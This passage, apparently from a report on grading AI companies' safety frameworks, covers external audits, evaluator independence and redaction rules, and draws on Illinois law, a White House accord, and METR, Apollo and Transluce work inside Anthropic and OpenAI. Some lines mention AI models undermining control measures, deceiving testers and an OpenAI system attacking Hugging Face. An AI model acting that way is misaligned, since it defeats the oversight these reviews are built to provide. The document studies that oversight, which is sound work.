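| If the filters stop fewer than 95, the engineer on duty suspends access within 24 hours. | System logs from any month with a low score, or a practice run that the reviewer watches |
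| Staff investigate every user report of a successful attack within three days. | A random sample of reports with opening and closing dates, and interviews with the staff who handled them |

The second control is specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether Larch broke it. If the filters stopped 91 requests in June and access stayed open for a week, the reviewer can record a violation without debating what "effective" means.

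But the company, or a firm it hires, usually writes the controls before the review, so it can make them easy. If Larch had left out the word "new", it could have sent the same 100 requests every month and fixed the filters for those alone. It could have passed every control while breaking the promise they were meant to represent. Graders should therefore look for a published list that shows which commitment each control comes from.

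Homewood and colleagues also describe grading the maturity of a process on five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized". For example, a company at the bottom level does little or no forecasting of when its models will reach capability thresholds, while one at the top makes consistently excellent forecasts that a reviewer can check. They think such grading probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs to define only the level that counts as compliance.

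### What companies promised in 2025

Stelling and colleagues gave G42 the highest score for external auditors, 90%. G42 had promised "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" and outside expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards.

Anthropic got 75% for promising third-party reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer could confirm that staff had written a report on a model's abilities and sent it to the right people, but not that the report was correct.

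OpenAI got 50%. It required outsiders to validate its security controls and stress test its safeguards, but it did not commit to audits of its risk assessments or of whether it followed its framework. Cohere got 25% for outside attempts to break into its systems, and Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 10% each for weaker references to outside expertise.

These scores need adjusting before anyone uses them to grade adherence, because the criterion also covers reviews of risks and safeguards. On adherence alone, OpenAI's promise scores 0%. Anthropic's scores about the same as G42's, because Anthropic's limit to procedure mainly excludes a review of adequacy. Graders can avoid this confusion by marking adherence and adequacy separately.

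Internal audits should not count toward either mark, though they can make an outside review cheaper by letting a company fix problems beforehand. They were even rarer in the 2025 frameworks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0%.

### Has anyone carried out the promised reviews?

A company can break a promise to hold an annual review. Homewood and colleagues recorded in 2025 that Anthropic and G42 had committed to reviews, but not whether either had completed one. Each company's first review was due by December 2026, unless the company had withdrawn its promise. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so a grader should check the current version.

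It is unclear whether those reviews took place. A company can commission a review without disclosing it, so a lack of publicity doesn't prove that it broke its promise. The grader should ask for the reviewer's name, the period covered and the overall result. If the company doesn't answer, the grader should record "none disclosed" and give no credit for a completed review, without accusing the company of anything.

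Graders can easily mistake other outside work for an adherence review. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mainly concerned whether the company's conclusions were right. Anthropic's outside certificate for information security covers only one part of its safety work. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed lapses of the sort an adherence review would publish, such as late tests, but its own disclosure is not independent confirmation that there were no others.

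### Illinois makes the audit a duty

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor reviews the developer's compliance with its duties to follow its own framework, publish model reports, and avoid misleading statements about risk.

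The deadlines for reporting incidents to the state are in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company met them. A grader can't assume that the Illinois audit will show whether Larch reported its altered logs on time.

The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe how the auditor reached the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law also has rules on the auditor's independence and pay.

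The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. Larch could write the rule about stopping 95 of 100 requests, follow it exactly and get a clean report, even though a criminal who kept trying would probably get through. A bad report doesn't automatically stop a release. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties, according to Latham & Watkins, are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

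Advocates had also pushed for mandatory audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois lawmakers kept the audit requirement but amended it after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The Daily Herald reports that the amendments clarified who may audit and what an audit should include, and added protections for proprietary information. The audit requirement starts a year after the law takes effect.

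The extra year may be necessary. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates at first, because traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

Two other states are working on standards and licensing for auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two new California laws. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. These measures may eventually help a grader judge an auditor's qualifications, but they aren't grounds for giving a company credit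 for an audit it hasn't had.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of safety controls. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent "external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

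Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, the accord's first deadline. The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the work, so a company could meet the commitment just by signing a contract.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire the people who are supposed to assess the controls a month before the minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. An auditor can spend that month planning, but can't yet know what a pass requires. The scope is unsettled too, because the "key areas" that the controls must monitor are not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting.

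The accord's audit differs from the Illinois one on most of the six decisions:

| Decision | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | An independent party with audit competence and access to experts in frontier AI safety | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| What they see | Everything reasonably necessary | No rule reported |
| What they assess | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Whether the company's controls work |
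| What outsiders learn | A summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish reported |
| What follows from a failure | Possible fines, but no automatic delay | The board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |
| When | Every year from 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |

Because the accord focuses on whether controls work, its audits could be more useful than a purely procedural review. An auditor might notice that criminals can keep rewording their requests, which a reviewer checking only Larch's framework would have no reason to report. But that auditor might never check whether the sales team waited for the filters to pass. A grader should read the contract's scope before counting the work as an audit of adherence.

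The accord's promise is a large change for Google, Meta and xAI, whose frameworks had earned only 10% for external auditors. xAI's Elon Musk signed the accord, and SpaceX is listed among the companies that agreed to the deadlines. A grader who follows SaferAI's rule and reads only the framework would give the companies no credit for the promise. A fairer approach is to note the accord separately and give credit once a company has named the auditor and published what the auditor will check.

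### Are the reviews worth having?

Cost is a real objection, especially for small companies, because some of the expense doesn't depend on the company's size. If ten reviewers each charge $15,000 a week for ten weeks at Larch, and Larch spends the same amount again on its own staff's time, the total would be $3 million. That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million, but 15% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Graders can reasonably expect less from the start-up, such as a review of its three most important commitments.

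On these invented figures, a large company could also save money by skipping its first Illinois audit and paying the maximum $1 million fine. The law therefore depends partly on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment.

False reassurance is a more serious problem because a weak review can look much like a strong one. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 70% chance that Larch follows its framework. If the reviewer would catch only 20% of companies that don't follow theirs, and never wrongly accuses one that does, a clean report should raise the grader's estimate only to 74%. If the reviewer would catch 90%, the estimate should rise to 96%. When a company announces only that "we passed an independent review", the public can't tell which kind of reviewer it had. Graders should give little credit for an announcement that omits what the reviewer saw and how many records they checked.

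Audits can have benefits even when they find no violations. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A credible review can also reassure rivals. Meta and OpenAI, for example, define acceptable risk partly by comparison with what other developers have released. If they had good evidence that their competitors were keeping their safety promises, they would have less reason to relax their own.

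A badly designed audit could make frameworks worse, because a company can avoid failing by promising less. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review of very vague commitments may become a box-ticking exercise. Suppose a company has 20 commitments, and the reviewer finds that it kept 12 and broke 2, but cannot judge the other 6 because they are too vague. If the company reports only the commitments that the reviewer could judge, its compliance rate is 12 out of 14, or 86%. It could raise that rate to 100% without changing anything it does by adding "as appropriate" to the two commitments it broke, which would make them too vague to judge as well.

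The grader can remove this incentive by dividing by all 20 commitments. Larch then scores 60% both before and after the wording change. If it clarifies one of the vague commitments and meets it, the score rises to 65%. Reviewers can list every commitment they couldn't judge, so the company knows which sentences to rewrite. A company could still raise its score by deleting its hardest commitments, but the grader should catch that when comparing the new text with the old.

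### Marking the audit

A grader can also use the three levels in Homewood and colleagues' scheme as a scale. Each of the six decisions gets 0 points if the company offers nothing, 1 for the minimalist option, 2 for the more ambitious one and 3 for the comprehensive one, such as an annual review.

The grader should take the lowest of the scores for reviewer, evidence and method and use it for all three, because these choices depend on one another. As Homewood and colleagues point out, an evaluation firm adds little if it sees only governance documents, and a review that uses a list of controls usually needs more detailed evidence. Adding the three scores as given would therefore overrate some reviews.

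Suppose Larch plans to hire an accounting firm and an evaluation firm (2 points), show them only governance documents (1), and use a detailed list of controls (3). It also plans to publish a summary (3), hold back releases until it complies in a few key areas (2), and repeat the review every year (3). The simple total would be 14 out of 18, or 78%. With the adjustment, the first three decisions earn 1 point each, and the total falls to 11 out of 18, or 61%. Larch could return to 78% by opening its procedural records and letting the reviewers interview staff.

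Half of the audit mark should depend on the promised review and half on the latest completed one, with both graded on the same scale. Larch's plan scores 61%, so Larch earns only 31% until it discloses a completed review. The share of commitments Larch kept belongs in a separate grade for adherence. If a bad result also lowered the audit mark, Larch could score higher by hiring a reviewer who found no violations.

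## Telling real scrutiny from nominal scrutiny

Larch's planned audit would earn 78% once the company opened its records and let reviewers interview staff. But Larch could hire a firm that gets half its income from Larch, and dismiss it if the early findings looked bad. Graders using most rubrics, including SaferAI's, would miss these problems because they credit the promise of an outside check, whatever its quality. Stelling and colleagues explain that judging quality would take internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

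Graders rarely have that evidence, but they can often find out the terms the outsiders work under. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, which it had studied with their developers. The testers were outsiders with relevant skills, but a confidentiality agreement covered all the work, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. A grader who only checked whether outsiders had tested the models would have given both companies credit.

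### Six tests of an outside check

| Test | What the grader asks | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who chooses the reviewers, who pays them, and who can end the work? | The company does all three |
| Access | Do the reviewers see only the model's answers, or also the model without safeguards, internal documents and staff? | They see only what customers see |
| Competence | Has this team done similar work before? | A well-known name with no record in the subject |
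| Time | How many people work for how long, and do they finish before the decision? | A few days just before release |
| Control of the report | Who decides what it concludes and when it appears? | The company approves the text |
| Consequences | What does the company have to do about a bad finding? | Nothing, or only "consider" it |

Who chooses the reviewer matters even when every candidate is honest. Suppose five firms could review Larch's filters, and the case is so close that each has an independent 50% chance of passing them. If Larch can learn how all five are leaning before it hires one, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one that would pass the filters, compared with a 50% chance of a pass if someone else picks the firm at random.

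Who pays reviewers and who can dismiss them can affect what they write. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also recorded fewer when one of them had visited the factory before. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. Less trained teams recorded fewer violations too, so a clean report may mean that the reviewer was too friendly or didn't know what to look for.

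Testers who see only the model's answers may mistake a refusal for an inability. Turning the safeguards off lets them measure what the model can do, but they need documents and interviews to learn how the company reached its decision. Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model comes too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo cites a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a problem that arose much earlier in development than such tests take place.

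Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

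- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a practice known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny pieces of soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. If every violation the auditors reported was real, then 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report, or 56%, were breaking the limit. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report, since the rate among all plants was 59%.

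Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better incentives mattered even when the auditors' skill was the same. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of being shut down by the regulator.

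The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Frontier AI has only a handful of qualified auditors, and they specialize, so a lottery might send an expert on biological weapons to examine how a company monitors its own AI agents. A more practical version would let an outside body choose from the two or three teams that could do the job. The company could object to a conflict of interest but couldn't choose the team.

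Paying reviewers centrally is easier because it doesn't require more evaluators. Companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could hire the reviewers. Donations serve a similar purpose for nonprofit evaluators, although a donor can also have a stake in the result.

Back-checks would suit the parts of a review that someone can repeat. Suppose an auditor checks 20 of Larch's controls and wrongly passes three. A second team that repeats four of the checks, chosen at random, has a 51% chance of finding at least one of the errors. That threat alone may make the auditor more careful. But a judgment about catastrophic risk is harder to repeat than a smoke reading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Two careful, honest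 teams could therefore disagree.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish the plants. Without such a regulator, a voluntary AI review may be just as accurate but have no effect.

### Non-interference, and twelve zeros

Non-interference is a company's promise not to suppress or edit the findings outside evaluators report. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies 0% for it, meaning that none of the frameworks mentioned it even in passing.

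The most likely reason is that few companies had firmly committed to outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, described outsiders repeating their tests but made this optional. A company that hasn't promised to invite evaluators has little reason to promise not to interfere with their reports. That promise is also unusually risky, because the company can't know what the evaluators will find.

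Companies that scored zero weren't necessarily suppressing reports. METR published a review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk in 2025, when Anthropic's framework didn't promise publication. But the public had no assurance that Anthropic would agree to publication again if the next review went badly.

A company can also interfere without vetoing anything, for example when its non-public information stays secret until it agrees to release it. For its report on four companies in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each one, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. Under a redaction rule, information appears unless the company objects, so every omission takes a deliberate act that the evaluator can describe.

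When models change quickly, delaying a report can be as effective as vetoing it. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if Larch releases a model every two months and can delay a report by 90 days, readers will learn about each model's problems after its replacement is on sale. A fair restriction on publication would apply only to the dangerous passage and have an end date.

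A framework could earn full marks by including a commitment like this: "Outside evaluators decide what their reports conclude. We may remove only dangerous details, personal data and trade secrets, within 14 days, and evaluators may disclose every removal and how it affects their conclusions." A company that merely "welcomes independent publication" might get 25%.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require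 certain narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

These terms apply to METR. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. A grader shouldn't assume that every outside evaluator has METR's freedom.

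Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Donations fund METR, which promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Bot Mutiny notes that METR used the free tokens mostly for data analysis in its November assessment of Anthropic.

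In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

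The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't expel its supervisor for writing a damaging report, but Anthropic could end its agreement with METR. Doing so would bring bad publicity, which is a real deterrent but a weaker one than a law. The social ties are a reason for caution, though METR's later conduct is some evidence that it isn't too close to Anthropic to criticize it. In November, METR published a less flattering estimate than Anthropic's own and complained that redactions had left readers too dependent on METR's judgment.

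Anthropic's claim that the redactions are narrow also needs checking against practice. For the November assessment, METR reported that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which isn't narrow. METR began that work in August, before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the newer terms may be narrower. A grader can check this by comparing METR's next report with the November one. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, the redactions still aren't narrow.

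### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

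The evaluators' own statements are more informative than the headline. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning, selected safety tests and many records of past runs. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a grader should ask whether OpenAI has rejected anyone.

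Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because it covers the models the public knows least about. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, it couldn't include that finding in the public report.

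Two other terms partly make up for this. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers can see where the assessment stopped. It will also give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to the committee. Unlike ordinary readers, committee members can press management for a response, but the public has to trust them to do it.

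Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. If all six work full time, that comes to about 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule for interviews is stricter, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that might embarrass it. If an engineer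 told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, but no document recorded this and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. An employee with a complaint is unlikely to come forward on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships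 with the assessors.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards) for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. The two agree on the run and METR's access to it, but METR sets its own priorities within those limits, which is a good sign of independence. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It therefore deserves little credit as scrutiny, though it may make the models safer.

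| Test | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic chose METR, doesn't pay it and could end the arrangement | OpenAI chose all four; it doesn't pay Transluce but approves its embedded staff |
| Access | Company equipment and internal tools, described as employee-like | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Competence | Long record of testing models and reviewing risk reports | Strong records, each in a particular specialty |
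| Time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
| Control of the report | No veto, narrow redactions | Redactions and requested delays; no results on internal-only models (Transluce) |
| Consequences | Mainly publicity | Publicity, and full findings to a board committee (Transluce) |

Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on access and control of the report. OpenAI's has one advantage, since four organizations with different specialties are less likely than one to overlook a problem. Neither fully passes the independence test, because each company chose its own reviewers.

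### Assurance levels and accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which would let readers tell a six-week pilot from a year of unrestricted inspection. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

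A review can't reach the top level if the company decides what reviewers may see, since a dishonest company would refuse any request that would expose it. A level describes how much deception a review could withstand, so a lower level doesn't imply that OpenAI or Anthropic deceived reviewers.

The AI Evaluator Forum has taken a simpler approach with AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under, which saves graders a lot of searching. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare their terms line by line.

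Accreditation would add a check on the reviewer to the levels, which describe only the review. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors, drawing on auditing in finance, health and environmental regulation. The board could check a firm's skills and finances once, so that each grader wouldn't have to. It could also withdraw accreditation from a firm that failed back-checks, so auditors would risk more than losing a client.

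With so few evaluators, strict rules could leave nobody to do the work. Accountants' rules on personal relationships might exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they come from the same small community as the developers. Under loose rules, an accreditor would certify reviewers who can't do the job or won't criticize a friend. The accreditor could start by requiring evaluators to disclose their ties and wait a set period before moving to or from a company they assess, then tighten the rules as the field grew. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

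### Partial credit and unearned trust

If graders gave no credit for imperfect scrutiny, companies would have little reason to start allowing it. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let in four assessors, and he thinks people should be glad it did, even though this falls short of Altman's pledge. Pilots can also lead to fuller reviews, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027. A restricted review can still find things, as METR's did at Anthropic.

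However, a weak review can leave the public worse informed than no review, because people may stop asking questions. Gyges finds the idea that METR could check Anthropic so implausible that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. That seems too strong, given what METR went on to publish. But a weak review can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. A legislator who hears that experts work inside every leading company may see less need for an audit law, without knowing that some of those experts can't publish what they learn about internal models.

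Cotra raises a different problem, which would remain even if evaluators were perfectly independent. If the public has to accept a reviewer's opaque judgment, other researchers can't criticize the reasoning or develop it into a standard. On this view, it is too early to "verify" or "audit" safety claims, because companies don't yet make claims structured clearly enough for anyone to verify. Publishing the evidence, even with no verdict, may then do more good than publishing only a verdict.

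A grader can take both sides seriously by crediting what a review produces and describing its limits next to the mark. The grader could fairly write "Transluce reviewed selected safety tests for six weeks and could not publish results on internal models," but not "Independently verified." As of early December 2026, OpenAI's new pilots deserve credit only as promises, because they have barely begun.

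### Adjusting a mark for quality

The guides for threshold reviews and audits already reward access and good timing, so deducting points for poor access or timing would count the same weakness twice. The guides measure independence, competence and control of the report less well. The grader can rate each of these as strong, partial or failed.

| Test | Strong | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
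| Independence | An outside body chooses and pays the reviewers, and the company can't dismiss them | The company chooses or pays them, but can't dismiss them without a public explanation, or doesn't pay them | The company chooses and pays them, and can dismiss them without explanation |
| Competence | The team has done similar work and covers the main skills needed | It covers some of them | No relevant record |
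| Control of the report | The company can remove only specified kinds of secrets, and reviewers can disclose every removal | The company can remove any non-public information or delay the report, but reviewers can disclose this | The company can block the report, change its findings or forbid reviewers to mention cuts |

The check keeps its full mark if all three tests are rated strong, 75% if the worst rating is partial, and 25% if any test fails. The worst rating decides the mark because strength on one test doesn't make up for failure on another. For example, a skilled reviewer is of little use to the public if the company can silence them.

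METR's review of Anthropic's August determination had earned 50%. METR rates strong on competence but only partial on independence, because Anthropic could choose another evaluator next time, and partial on control of the report, because Anthropic could redact anything non-public. These ratings lower the mark to about 38%. Narrower redactions alone wouldn't raise it, since the independence rating would still be partial.

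The mark for Larch's planned audit starts at 78%. The accounting firm and the evaluation firm are competent, and they control their report except for specified secrets. But Larch chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them without giving a reason, so the mark falls to a quarter of that, about 19%. If Larch promised to publish its reasons for any dismissal, along with a reply from the firms, the mark would rise to about 58%.

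## Combining the marks, with one framework graded from start to finish

A grader now has separate marks for the framework's text, the published results, outside review, notice to governments, and audits. To combine them, the grader has to choose weights, and different weights can reverse a ranking based on the same marks.

### Two companies that swap places

SaferAI's 2025 marks show how little it takes. Consider only two parts of its rubric: the pair of criteria on sharing results and non-interference, which together carry 1.25% of the total, and external auditors, which carry 2.5%. Because of the zeros for non-interference, the first mark is 0.85 times a company's score for sharing results. Auditors count twice as much, so the subscore is

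(results mark + 2 × auditor mark) / 3

OpenAI's marks of 64% and 50% give it a subscore of (64 + 100) / 3, or about 55%.

| Company | Results mark | Auditor mark | Auditors count double | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| G42 | 0–21% | 90% | 60–67% | 45–56% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 10% | 21% | 26% |

G42 was outside the top four for sharing results, where several companies got 0% or 25%, so the table gives it a range. Across that range, OpenAI is ahead with equal weights and G42 is ahead when the mark for auditors counts double. Anthropic's subscore barely changes because its two marks are almost the same.

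OpenAI earns its points mainly by promising to publish results, and G42 by promising audits. Someone who wants to know what a new model can do should prefer OpenAI's promise, while someone who doubts that companies keep their word should prefer G42's. A combined score hides this difference, so the grader should publish the separate marks for disclosure and outside review alongside it.

A criterion's scope can affect the result even more than its weight. If SaferAI's auditor criterion counted only reviews of adherence, OpenAI's score on it would fall from 50% to 0%, and its subscore would fall from 55% to 21%.

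A grader can extend the calculation to the criteria on vetting tests, replicating them, and reporting on risks and governance. These and the criteria above make up 9.5% of SaferAI's total. The grader again multiplies each mark by its weight, adds the products and divides by 9.5.

### Which OpenAI framework to grade

OpenAI has two public frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary, and its latest published version appears to be version 2, from April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers OpenAI's legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

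The two frameworks don't match exactly. In the voluntary framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the legal one, the definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Harmful manipulation is a risk category in the legal framework, but OpenAI handles persuasion outside the voluntary one. The legal document is only the public summary of a longer framework required in Europe. A grader who read just one would miss commitments, so the grade below covers both.

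It may not stay current for long. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework and intended to involve external organizations. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

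### The marks

The first grade counts only what OpenAI has promised in the two documents. In the second grade, known practice counts for half of each mark, except the mark for the framework itself, where it affects only the part on revisions. The five criteria have equal weight.

| Criterion | Clause relied on | Text alone | With practice | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and revisions | Halt development at the highest threshold; publish material changes within 30 days | 44% | 48% | A definition of sufficient safeguards, and notice before changes take effect |
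| Assessment results | Publish test scope, results and reasoning for "major deployments" | 75% | 60% | Covering every frontier release and marking every redaction |
| Outside review of threshold determinations | Outside tests if OpenAI deems them warranted, "when available and feasible" | 23% | 41% | An outside verdict on every determination |
| Notice to governments | Report incidents by the legal deadlines | 8% | 21% | Telling a named office within days that a model has reached a threshold |
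| Audit of adherence | None | 0% | 0% | A named auditor, with a published scope that includes adherence |
| Average | | 30% | 34% | |

### The framework and the results

OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability threshold. A model at the High level significantly increases existing dangers and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

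Three of five important commitments are clear enough for two graders to agree on what would break them. OpenAI promises to run a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment, publish the results, and publicly acknowledge any decision to relax its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model is much harder to check. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* likewise complains that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance.

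The fifth commitment looks firm, but events in 2026 exposed a gap in its wording. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

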